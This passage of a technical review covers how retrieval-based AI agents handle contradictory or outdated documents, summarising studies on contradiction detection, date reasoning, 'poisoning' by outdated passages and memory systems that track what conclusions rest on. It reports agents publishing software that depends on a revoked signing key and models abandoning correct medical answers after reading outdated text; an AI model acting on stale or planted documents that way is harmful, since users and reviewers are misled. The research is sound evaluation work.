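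Overall accuracy improved much less. On the affected questions, it was 66.5% with only the original documents in the store, 61% after unchecked uploads and 63.5% with the check. The 2.5-point gain from the check was not statistically significant. The answering model rarely repeated altered values even without the check, perhaps because many were implausible, so the check had little to fix. A wrong but plausible hotel cap might do more harm. But the researchers simulated a user who resolved every real conflict correctly, so actual staff would probably benefit less.

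### When real conflicts are rare

The 95.1% figure also depends on how many conflicts the researchers put into the test. More than a third of the pairs that reached the model were real conflicts. The proportion is likely to be much lower in an ordinary store, and the same model would then raise many more false alarms for each real conflict.

If r is the share of judged pairs that really conflict, R the share of conflicts the model catches, and f the share of harmless pairs it flags, then:

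share of alerts that are real = rR / (rR + (1 − r)f)

In the upload test, R was 0.787, and f was 9 out of 396, or about 2.3%. A store of a million chunks with 0.72 pairs per chunk gives 720,000 pairs to judge. The table shows what would happen at different conflict rates, all of them assumed:

| Judged pairs that conflict | Conflicts caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
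| 1 in 10 | 56,700 | 14,700 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,700 | 16,200 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 570 | 16,300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 57 | 16,400 | 0.3% |

If one pair in 1,000 conflicted, reviewers would go through almost 17,000 alerts to find about 570 conflicts, and the model would miss another 150.

These figures could be too optimistic. The false-alarm rate is based on only nine false alarms. The model flagged 5 of 333 pairs of near-identical text but 4 of 63 harmless pairs from different documents. If most harmless pairs in a company's store resemble the second group, only about 1% of alerts would be real contradictions.

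The number of pairs per chunk may also rise. The test documents covered unrelated subjects, so most chunks had few similar neighbours. If a company had hundreds of pages about travel, the chunks from those pages would have more, up to the limit of 30. Sami and colleagues, who used no similarity cut-off, had about 18 pairs per clause. At that rate, a million chunks would produce 18 million pairs and about 400,000 false alarms.

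A second reading would help. In tests by Sami and colleagues, adding the surrounding text cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5 in one set of policies and from 29 to 6 in the other. A similar reduction would leave about 3,000 of the 16,300 false alarms, and roughly 15% of alerts would be real. One team could review that many alerts, though it would still be a lot of work.

Checking at upload also spreads the work out. If a company adds 1,000 chunks a day, the software checks about 720 pairs and raises about 16 false alarms. At the one-in-1,000 rate, it catches a real conflict roughly every other day. One person could keep up, but someone who dismisses nearly thirty false alarms for every real conflict may start dismissing every alert.

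A full sweep is more practical for a limited set of documents. For example, a company could check its travel and expenses rules, which the agent uses to approve or refuse claims, and skip old project reports.

### Starting from a single fact

A program can also take one statement at a time and search the store for anything that contradicts it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford that does this for Wikipedia. A language model searches for passages related to the statement, checks them, and uses what it finds to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how people or places with similar names differ, and ask for an explanation of a technical term. It then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the statement is to conflict with something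 else, and shows a person the evidence.

Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer listed Lúcio Costa as 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. Finding this contradiction requires looking up Costa's birth date and calculating his age, and the two passages might not be close together in a search index.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small and used articles known to contain several inconsistencies, so it doesn't show how useful the tool would be on a typical page. Editors complained mainly about CLAIRE's speed, interface and false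 alarms.

The researchers also ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23. From this, Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, contradict another fact there. The true rate may be higher because CLAIRE misses some conflicts.

About half of these alerts were real, although the researchers had planted no conflicts. CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of the other 677 facts, or 3.1%, so its false-alarm rate was no lower than the upload check's. Its alerts were more often right because conflicts were fairly common and the researchers counted facts instead of pairs. A fact counts as inconsistent if it conflicts with any of its many possible partners.

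To test automatic detection, the researchers built WikiCollide, a set of 955 human-checked Wikipedia facts, 34.7% of them inconsistent. CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, reached an AUROC of 75.1%, where 50% is chance. A simpler program that searched once and then judged all the results together reached 73%, so CLAIRE's extra steps added little. GPT-4o is now old, and current models would probably do better.

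More than half of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide involved numbers, and many were off by one, often in a year. CLAIRE's false alarms came from confusing people with the same name, treating rounded figures as errors, and comparing facts about different periods. The last mistake would be common in the hotel example, where €150 in February and €180 in March are both correct.

### How often company documents conflict

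How useful a sweep is depends on how often documents conflict, but nobody appears to have published that rate for a company's internal documents. Most research uses conflicts that the researchers created. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that answer questions from workplace records, notes that other recent benchmarks simulate the documents too.

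The closest measurements come from privacy policies. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for promises that another part of the same policy undermines, such as "we do not sell your personal information" followed by a description of sharing data with advertisers. Software paired promises with practices, and a panel of three language models voted on each pair. The panel confirmed at least one contradiction at 15 of 123 companies with 2026 policies and 42 of 115 with 2015 policies. Brackin used different filters for the two groups, so the figures don't show that policies improved. A later run without the similarity threshold raised the share from 12.2% to 20.3% for 2026 and from 36.5% to 40.9% for 2015.

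No person checked the panel's verdicts, and many of the pairs are misleading but not strictly incompatible. PolicyLint, an older program, searched 11,430 Android app policies for direct logical contradictions and for definitions that differ between sections, and found them in 14.2% of the policies. Both studies compared each public document only with itself. They suggest that companies often contradict themselves even in texts that lawyers have probably reviewed, but they don't show how often an internal manual disagrees with a wiki page.

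The Defense Department's personnel rules are closer to an internal document store. Sami and colleagues confirmed two conflicts in them. In one, a volume gives people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses, while another volume requires the hiring office to select the spouse if the spouse is among the best-qualified candidates.

The rules contained 2,449 clauses, so the two conflicts amount to about one per 1,200 clauses. The assumption of one conflict in 1,000 judged pairs gives a similar figure of one per 1,400 chunks. But a chunk usually holds several clauses, and the method misses some conflicts, so the true rate per chunk was probably higher. It may lie between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 rows of the table. The share of real alerts was also low in this case, as only two of the software's 30 candidates were real conflicts.

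Formal rules may also conflict less often than the mixture of policies, FAQ pages and team notes in a typical company index. A company can estimate its own rate fairly cheaply by copying the Wikipedia study. It could draw 700 statements at random from its index, have software search for contradictions to each one, and have staff check the alerts. If only one or two alerts are real contradictions, a search of the whole index would probably not be worth the cost.

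### Conflicts among three documents

Some conflicts appear only when three or more documents are compared. Suppose one document requires staff at the annual conference to stay at the conference hotel, a second gives that hotel's price as €210 a night, and a third bans spending more than €180 a night. Any two of these are consistent, but someone who attends can't follow both rules at that price. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) calls this a conditional contradiction, because the third document makes the other two conflict.

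*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of statements can be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair is consistent. Checking every group of three is infeasible, since a million chunks form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ such groups.

The method starts from a set of related statements and asks a model whether all of them can be true together. If not, the software splits the set in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both are consistent, the conflict must involve statements from each, so the software includes all of one half in each test while it narrows down the other. It ends with a minimal group of statements that can't all be true, like the kernels and nogoods of the earlier theories. With a perfectly reliable model, the number of questions grows only with the size of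 the conflicting group times the logarithm of the size of the full set.

The software then deletes a small number of statements whose removal resolves every conflict it has found. In tests with several models, this kept many more correct statements than asking a model to clean up the whole set at once. In the hotel example, deletion could remove the price, which is correct, so a company would do better to stop after the search and show the three statements to a person. Someone also has to choose the set first, and the model's answers become less reliable as the set grows. The method could check a few dozen travel rules, but it would miss a conflict between a travel rule and a supplier contract clause unless the set included both.

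## Can a model tell that a document no longer applies?

Searching a large document store for contradictions takes a lot of work, and someone then has to retire each outdated document. A company could skip much of that work if the model itself could recognize expired passages. Most files carry a date and the agent's software can supply today's, so developers who leave conflicts to the answering model expect it to work out whether a passage still applies. Records managers and builders of temporal memory reply that an issue date doesn't show when a rule ended, so a person or a program has to record the end date.

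### One outdated passage against a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which the model sees only the outdated passage. They wrote a question for each of their 317 reversals (100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software) and first asked it without any document. If a model answered correctly, they asked it again with a one-line passage that gave a year and the old recommendation. The poisoning rate is the share of these correct answers that became wrong when the passage was added, so it excludes questions the model got wrong on its own.

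On the medical questions, a passage with a neutral heading and no instruction changed 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's to wrong ones. When the researchers told the models to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none, out of 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

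Companies often give their agents this kind of instruction because they don't want the model to answer from its training when their own documents say something else. On public matters such as drug doses, the instruction weakens the protection that the model's training gives against an outdated memo.

With the instruction in place, the rates varied a great deal by field:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
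|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall. GPT-5.5, which is newer and much stronger, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without documents, but abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated passage. It also abandoned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. GPT-5.5 probably received the standard prompt in this research, which labelled the old passage "Most current retrieved documentation" and told the model to follow it. If so, the 74 cases reflect the misleading prompt as much as poor judgement about dates.

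Telling models to distrust documents would be a bad remedy. All 12 models in the main comparison did worse on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 100% on the long-settled reversals and 87% on the recent ones. When six open models received an up-to-date passage, it corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong medical answers and made none of their right answers wrong. The models followed both current and outdated passages.

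### The same passage on two dates

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help a model distinguish the two. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources clearly show when the old recommendation ended. They kept the passage, question and answer options the same and changed only the question's date, from a day when the recommendation held to a day after it had ended. In the hotel example, this would mean giving the agent Policy A and asking for the cap twice, with the question dated first February 2026 and then April.

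If R is the share of cases in which the model chooses the old answer, the measure is:

gap = R(while the passage holds) − R(after it has ended)

A model that switches correctly every time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers ran the test with dates alone, then with the end of validity stated in a sentence, then with the same information in a small table:

| Model | Dates alone | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
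|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the end was stated, the two large models switched almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a validity rule but don't reliably infer one from dates. This is partly because they lack information. If a prompt contains an old recommendation and today's date, nothing in it shows that the recommendation has ended, so a model can answer correctly only if it learned of the change in training. A new employee who found Policy A in April 2026 couldn't tell either. Models never learn about changes to a company's private rules in training, so a better model wouldn't solve the problem.

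To see how the large models use the date, the researchers also ran a prompt with a date on which the recommendation held and another with a later date, then copied the model's internal activations for the date from the first run into the second. This moved the model back to the old answer about as strongly as changing the date itself. Copying the activations around the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the network responsible for the shift also contributed when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked a number against a limit. The experiment used at most 20 reversals per model, but it suggests that once somebody has stated an end date, the model only has to make a simple comparison.

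### Guessing from the kind of fact

When a document has no end date, a model might still judge how likely its facts are to have changed. A 2024 limit on hotel spending may well be out of date, but the year the company was founded will not have changed. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tests whether models reason this way. Its benchmark, WikiRecentChanges, has 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as the team an athlete plays for, and a similar number that don't change, such as birthplaces.

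Eight open models each answered questions that came with one short passage. When the fact in question was stable, the passage was false, so the model should have kept its own answer. When the fact had changed, the passage was true and newer than nearly all the models' training data, so the model should have accepted it. Most models followed the passage in both cases. Qwen3-8B gave the false answer for 87% of stable facts and the correct new answer for 81% of changed ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, the rates were 58% and 64%, respectively.

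In its written reasoning for a sample of 1,000 answers about stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B identified whether the fact could change in 79% of cases but used this to decide in only 3.5%. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones, but when told to follow the document, it answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly.

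Asking the models to consider whether a fact changes over time made them write about this more often, but did little for stable facts. For changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers rose from 64% to 75%. Adding only today's date and the date when the model's training data ends raised the figure to 71%, which was most of the gain. A company can add both dates to its prompt at almost no cost.

### When the model also has the current version

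A model has a better chance of telling that a document is outdated when the search also returns the new one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much an outdated passage still affects the model in that situation. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, built 96,124 questions from those facts, and used 10,000 of the questions for testing. The prompt gave the current date and the time each passage was last modified, and told the model to prioritize the newest information.

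The table compares two sets of three passages, both of which include the current passage. The first set adds two irrelevant passages, and the second adds one irrelevant passage and one outdated one. In the remaining answers, the model answered that it didn't know.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
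| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The best passage order depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B did much better with the oldest first (64% against 41%). A company that sorts passages by date should therefore test both orders on its own model.

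Ranking older documents lower in the search reduced the share of questions for which an outdated document appeared in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current document from 87% to 70%.

Later models resist outdated passages better than these 2024 models do. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.8-27B on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Adding outdated pages to the ones needed for the answer lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 70% to 64%.

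Hu and colleagues also point out that nearly all the outdated passages in *HoH* are older than the correct one, so a model can do well by always picking the newest. When they added newer pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about a US record instead of the world record, GPT-5.4 mini's loss grew to 15 points. If the company reissued its Swiss notice in May 2026, the notice could mislead a model in the same way, because it would be the newest document about hotel caps but wrong for most trips.

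*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi et al., 2025), a healthcare study, proves less about this question than it first appears to. The researchers took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets. Five models (Falcon3-7B, Gemma 3 270M, GPT-OSS-20B, Med-LLaMA3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B) answered them from abstracts of medical papers published between 1975 and 2025. The researchers gave the models the five most relevant abstracts, the five that contradicted the others most, or the five that contradicted them least, and compared the answers with the leaflets in each case.

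The paper reports that word overlap with the leaflets fell by 18.2% when the models received the contradictory abstracts, but its results table gives about 12%. The least contradictory abstracts also lowered it by about 9%, so most of the fall probably came from less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct, and the researchers didn't test old abstracts separately from new ones.

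The most direct evidence comes from internet standards. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four models on 48 technical documents that a later one had replaced. Each model checked an answer that cited the old document. It saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and Gemma 4 26B 31. When the question concerned a date before the replacement existed, so citing the old document was right, Claude objected three times and the others never did. Capable models can therefore compare dates well when they have both versions.

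The models were less reliable at judging what a newer document does to an older one. Shah and colleagues included 48 pairs in which the newer document amended only part of the older one, which stayed in force. Each model wrongly treated between six and nine of the older documents as replaced, always where the titles were nearly identical. When a real replacement had a different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 cases and Claude caught 7. The models seem to have treated similar titles as evidence of replacement. They would probably connect "Travel policy 2026" with "Travel policy 2024", but might miss that a new document called "Accommodation limits" ends part of the old policy.

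### Dates that mean something else

A file can have dates that are irrelevant to whether its contents apply, such as the hotel FAQ's upload date in April 2026. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested how such a date affects models. They gave each model an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, with the correct time of each revision, and asked about a date when the newer version applied. They also gave each version a collection date, the day software fetched the copy.

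The researchers then swapped only the collection dates, so that the older version seemed to have been fetched on the day the question asked about and the newer one a day later. Across 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. On a smaller set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. The effect was much smaller when the collection dates were months away from the date in the question. An employee who asks in April about a hotel in April, just after somebody uploads the FAQ, would be in the situation where the losses were large.

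Newer models and longer reasoning reduced the loss. Qwen3.5-35B lost 11 points instead of 30 when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the 128 pages. A stray upload date is a smaller risk for a company that uses one of the leading models than for one that runs a small model on its own computers.

Search software that ranks by date has the same weakness, and a better model doesn't remove it. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, a program that reorders the search results before the model sees them. It scores each document d for a question q as:

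score = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 s(d)

Here r is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest candidate gets 0 and the newest gets 1, and s is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacement and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested the program on medical and legal questions with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o, using one current and two outdated documents per question. With correct dates, it lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but the rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to 1 point worse. With wrong dates, the program never put the current document first.

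Suppose the program ranks Policy A from 2024, the FAQ and Policy B from 2026. If the FAQ is dated 2025, it gets 0.25 from the middle term and Policy B gets 0.5, so the FAQ can rank above Policy B only if its similarity to the question is at least 0.5 higher, which is unlikely. If the FAQ is dated 2026, the year it was uploaded, both get 0.5 and the text more similar to the question ranks higher. That could easily be the FAQ, because it is written as questions.

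### What the hotel policies should state

The safest approach is to write the period of validity into the documents themselves. For the hotel cap, it would take three short statements per document:

| Statement | Policy A | Policy B | FAQ page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights covered | January 2024 to 28 February 2026 | From 1 March 2026 | January 2024 to 28 February 2026 |
| Countries covered | All until 30 June 2025, then all except Switzerland | All except Switzerland | All until 30 June 2025, then all except Switzerland |
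| Relation to other documents | Policy B sets the cap for later nights | Replaces the hotel cap in Policy A and nothing else | Repeats the cap in Policy A |

The last row matters because models have trouble telling a full replacement from a partial amendment. If Policy A also contains rules on rail travel, the words "and nothing else" keep those rules in force. The software should attach these statements to every chunk.

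Software usually can't recover the dates if nobody writes them down. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a retrieval system that records the period when a fact was true only if the text states it, which, according to its documentation, the text rarely does in most collections. The system treats a fact with no stated period as valid at all times, so Policy A's €150 cap would never expire unless a later document replaced it in the index. The author of Policy A couldn't have known in January 2024 when the cap would end, so somebody has to add the end date when Policy B comes out.

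Upload and fetch dates should stay out of the prompt, at least for smaller models. Oh and colleagues found that showing a real fetch date, the same for both versions, lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 points compared with omitting it, although the difference was statistically clear for only three of the five open models.

A partly completed record of replacements can do harm. Shah and colleagues gave their four models a line from such a record beside the two documents. When the record was correct, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as in force:

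| Model | Errors caught from the texts alone (of 24) | With a line reading "in force" | With that line and a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

When the line was changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true, the models still missed most of the replaced documents they had stopped catching. The warning worked for three of the four models, but those three also went back to treating some amended documents as replaced. The software should therefore print a status only if a person has confirmed it, and print nothing otherwise. Many systems instead show every document as current until somebody changes the status.

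The company can check the result by asking the agent for the cap on 20 February and on 12 March 2026, with both Policy A and Policy B in the prompt. The answers should be €150 and €180. If a small model gets either wrong even with the periods stated, as the 7 and 8 billion parameter models often did, software should choose the policy by date instead.

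## Can an agent keep track of what its conclusions rest on?

An end date on Policy A stops software from applying the policy after it expires, but it doesn't remove the agent's stored note that booking 71 breaks the cap. Truth maintenance can reliably withdraw that note if the list of reasons stored with it is correct.

Developers who leave judgement to the answering model doubt that a language model can list what each conclusion rests on from ordinary text. They would have the agent reread the current documents each time. That is safer, but it repeats much of the work a memory is meant to save. Researchers have now measured how many of these links a model misses and how much checking it saves by recording the others.

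### A failure announced far from where it matters

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* gives the example of an agent that publishes software. In the first conversation, a user pastes a component list showing that a library called grouse v2 uses a model called aspen v3, which depends on a signing key called onyx v4. The agent checks all three and records that they passed. In the 23rd conversation, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. In the 29th, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

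The agent's memory contains the verdict that grouse v2 passed, which was true when the agent stored it. The revocation notice mentions only the key and the request mentions only the library, so a search for the library returns the old verdict and nothing about the key. The replacement rule used in temporal memory doesn't help, because "onyx v4 is revoked" and "grouse v2 passed" are about different things and don't contradict each other. An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published the library without rechecking it.

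A better model would not solve this. If two stores are identical except that only one records the revocation, a search may return the same passages from both. The agent then sees the same text and will act the same way, although publishing is right for one store and wrong for the other. It can avoid the error only by checking again. In the hotel example, a search for booking 71 could return the old finding but not Policy B, because that policy doesn't mention any booking.

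### Writing the link down with the verdict

The reasons for a verdict are easy to record at the moment the agent reaches it, because they are in the conversation or among the passages it has just retrieved. Tether, the memory system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, relies on this. After each conversation, a language model stores the new facts and verdicts, and attaches to each verdict the exact versions of the things it rests on. The rule for whether a version v passes is:

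pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u₁) and … and pass(uₖ)

Here own(v) is true if nothing is wrong with v itself, and u₁ to uₖ are the versions that v rests on directly. If the key fails, the model aspen v3 and the library fail too.

When the agent later looks up a verdict, software follows the links through the whole store, including records that the search did not return. If any item in the chain has failed, is unsettled or has a newer version, the software shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The software's check takes about 0.07 milliseconds and needs no language model.

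Software recalculates which verdicts to withdraw at every lookup and never saves the result. When the researchers saved the withdrawn verdicts instead, the agent published 2.0% of objects with a failed dependency, up from 0.3%, partly because the model that updates the memory then left more failed items marked as passing. The rate was 2.6% when the agent was shown the linked records and left to reason about them. Similarly, *RECON* (2026), a benchmark on which conclusions survive when a fact becomes invalid, found that long chains of dependencies limited performance even when the researchers supplied the dependency graph. Ordinary software should therefore follow the links.

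### How much the links helped

The researchers tested Tether on Fallout, a generator of simulated conversations about software, research projects and manufacturing. The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object. They told the agent to reuse what its memory had established and check only the rest. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was used for every role, including the agent and the model that wrote the memories.

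| Memory | Objects with a failed dependency that the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with every verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The agent with Tether made 37% fewer checks per request than the agent that checked everything. When facts were stored separately, the error rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away. Enlarging the search didn't fix this. Even when both the agent and the model writing its memory could see the entire store, the agent published 25% of the affected objects.

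With Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and updates them, the agent was confident enough to skip half the checks, and was often wrong to do so. A-Mem, which keeps linked notes, and Graphiti, the temporal memory engine described earlier, look much safer, but mainly because the agent didn't trust them and rechecked most objects. In a separate test, the researchers told the agent to rely on its memory, and it published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

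Graphiti also had trouble recording the failures. It stores each fact as a relation between two things, but "the key is revoked" involves only one. Of 240 revocations, 56 left no fact about the revoked item.

Tether withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, always because a newer version of something in the chain existed. Checking again doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to repeat the check each time. An expenses agent that linked its findings to "travel policy, 2024 version" would lose its correct finding about booking 58 at every lookup after Policy B arrived. To avoid this, the links have to name the cap for each night, as they must in Doyle's system.

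### When the reason arrives in another conversation

In the main test, users stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for the check, and Tether's model recorded 99.8% of the links. Information rarely arrives this neatly in office work. The researchers also ran a smaller test of 20 worlds in which the dependencies could come in a separate conversation.

The agent published 9.4% of the affected objects when the user stated the dependency before the check, and 22.1% when the user stated it afterwards. Every link the model recorded was correct, but it missed 16% of the links when the dependency came first and 34% when it came later. When the dependency came first, the model recorded the link whenever the search returned the relevant fact (274 links) and never when it didn't (52 links). When the dependency came later, the model had to amend a verdict already in the store,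 and it often added the dependency as a new fact instead, leaving the verdict unchanged.

This matters more than the headline figure for an agent that works from company documents, because a policy, its exceptions and a finding based on them usually enter the store at different times. The researchers advise that an agent that must not fail even once should check everything when its links are incomplete.

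Weaker models also recorded less. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote the memory and acted on it, it published 11% of the affected objects using Tether and 84% using separate facts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B published 30% and 78%. Many of these errors occurred because the model never recorded failures that the user had mentioned in passing.

Missing links do more harm in longer chains. If a model misses each link with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of d links is broken somewhere is:

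1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

With p at 10%, that is 10% for a conclusion one step from its source and 27% for one three steps away. The researchers checked the effect by deleting recorded links at random. When they deleted 10% of the links, the agent published 10.5% of the affected objects, and when they deleted 20%, it published 21.2%. Adding false links did not make the agent less safe, but it led to more checking. With about one false link for every five real ones, the agent's checks per unaffected object doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. This supports the earlier advice to prefer too many links to too few.

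### Links supplied by people, and the loss of history

*PACMI* sets aside the problem of finding links and asks what a memory can do once it has them. Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland is first author of this paper and the one on Tether, so the two are not independent evidence. Annotators supplied the dependencies between stored memories. When new evidence arrives, a model decides which memory it replaces, and software then follows the links and gives each memory one of four states. In the hotel example, they would look like this:

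| State | Meaning | Example after Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current answers | The €180 cap for 12 March |
| Needs verification | Rests on something that has changed | "Booking 71 breaks the cap" |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | A decision to refuse booking 71 based on that finding |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | The €150 cap for 12 March |

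The search ranks memories by these states as well as by relevance. It favours active memories for questions about the present, and historical and superseded ones for questions about the past.

On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, the system's accuracy was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the strongest alternative, an imitation of A-Mem. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact was still true. The system did well on these largely because a separate step compared each question with the outdated facts and warned the answering model. Without that step, accuracy fell to 0.83.

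The system made 3 errors when it followed the links and 11 when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The links may not have been needed in this test, because each case had only six old memories and the model usually saw the new evidence beside them. In Fallout, where a failure and its consequences could be many conversations apart, the links mattered a great deal. The cases in *PACMI* also contained no linked memory that should have survived the change, so they cannot show whether the system would wrongly discard the finding about booking 58.

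The researchers' clearest result came from testing a memory in which a model rewrites outdated entries. It identified every entry that the new evidence replaced and answered every question about the present correctly. But its accuracy on questions about the past was 0.42, because the rewriting had destroyed the old values. Systems that kept the old entries scored between 0.95 and 1.00.

An expenses agent that rewrote its own verdicts in this way could not show an auditor what it had concluded on 5 February. It should mark an old conclusion as withdrawn and keep the original text.

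### Changes that nobody states

Fallout's users state their dependencies somewhere, but the users in *STALE* never do. One says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, so an assistant that then suggests a cycling route has failed to infer that the user probably can't cycle. In simpler cases, both messages concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

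The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the 1,200 test questions right. When asked directly about an outdated memory, it recognised that the memory was outdated 92% of the time for changes to the same fact and 69% of the time for knock-on changes like the broken leg. But when the question assumed the old fact, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?", it resisted the outdated premise only 30% and 14% of the time, respectively. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably score higher.

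The memory systems in the test mostly stored the new message without reconsidering the old one. LightMem, which did best among the existing systems, recalled three entries when the new message arrived. The old entry was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of these old entries needed an update. CUPMem, an alternative introduced with the benchmark, looks for affected memories in related areas of the user's life when a message arrives and retires them before anyone asks. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. This strongly supports working out a message's consequences when it is stored, although even CUPMem applied the change to an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, less than half the time.

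Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, try to recover the missing links explicitly. Their system, StateGraph, uses clues such as a shared task or the word "because" to find pairs of memories that might depend on each other. For each pair, it then asks a model whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise no longer held and everything else stayed the same.

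This question identifies the right links in the hotel example. If Policy A no longer governed the night of 12 March, the finding about booking 71 would no longer hold, so that link is strict. The finding about booking 58 would still hold, so it has no link to the policy. If a claim needs a manager's signature both because of its price and because it was booked late, the need for a signature is only weakly linked to the price. The system withdraws a conclusion only if a strict link fails and no other support remains. It marks a weakly linked conclusion as uncertain if it has no other support. The check for other support matters because Park and colleagues found that models on their own often drop conclusions that still have good support.

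On StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases that the researchers wrote, the search for candidates proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies. Filtering the candidates with the counterfactual question reduced over-invalidation, the withdrawal of conclusions that should have stood, from 19.0% to 5.2%. StateGraph identified which later conclusions a change affected with an F1 score of 79.5, compared with 59.5 for a model that just read the full history.

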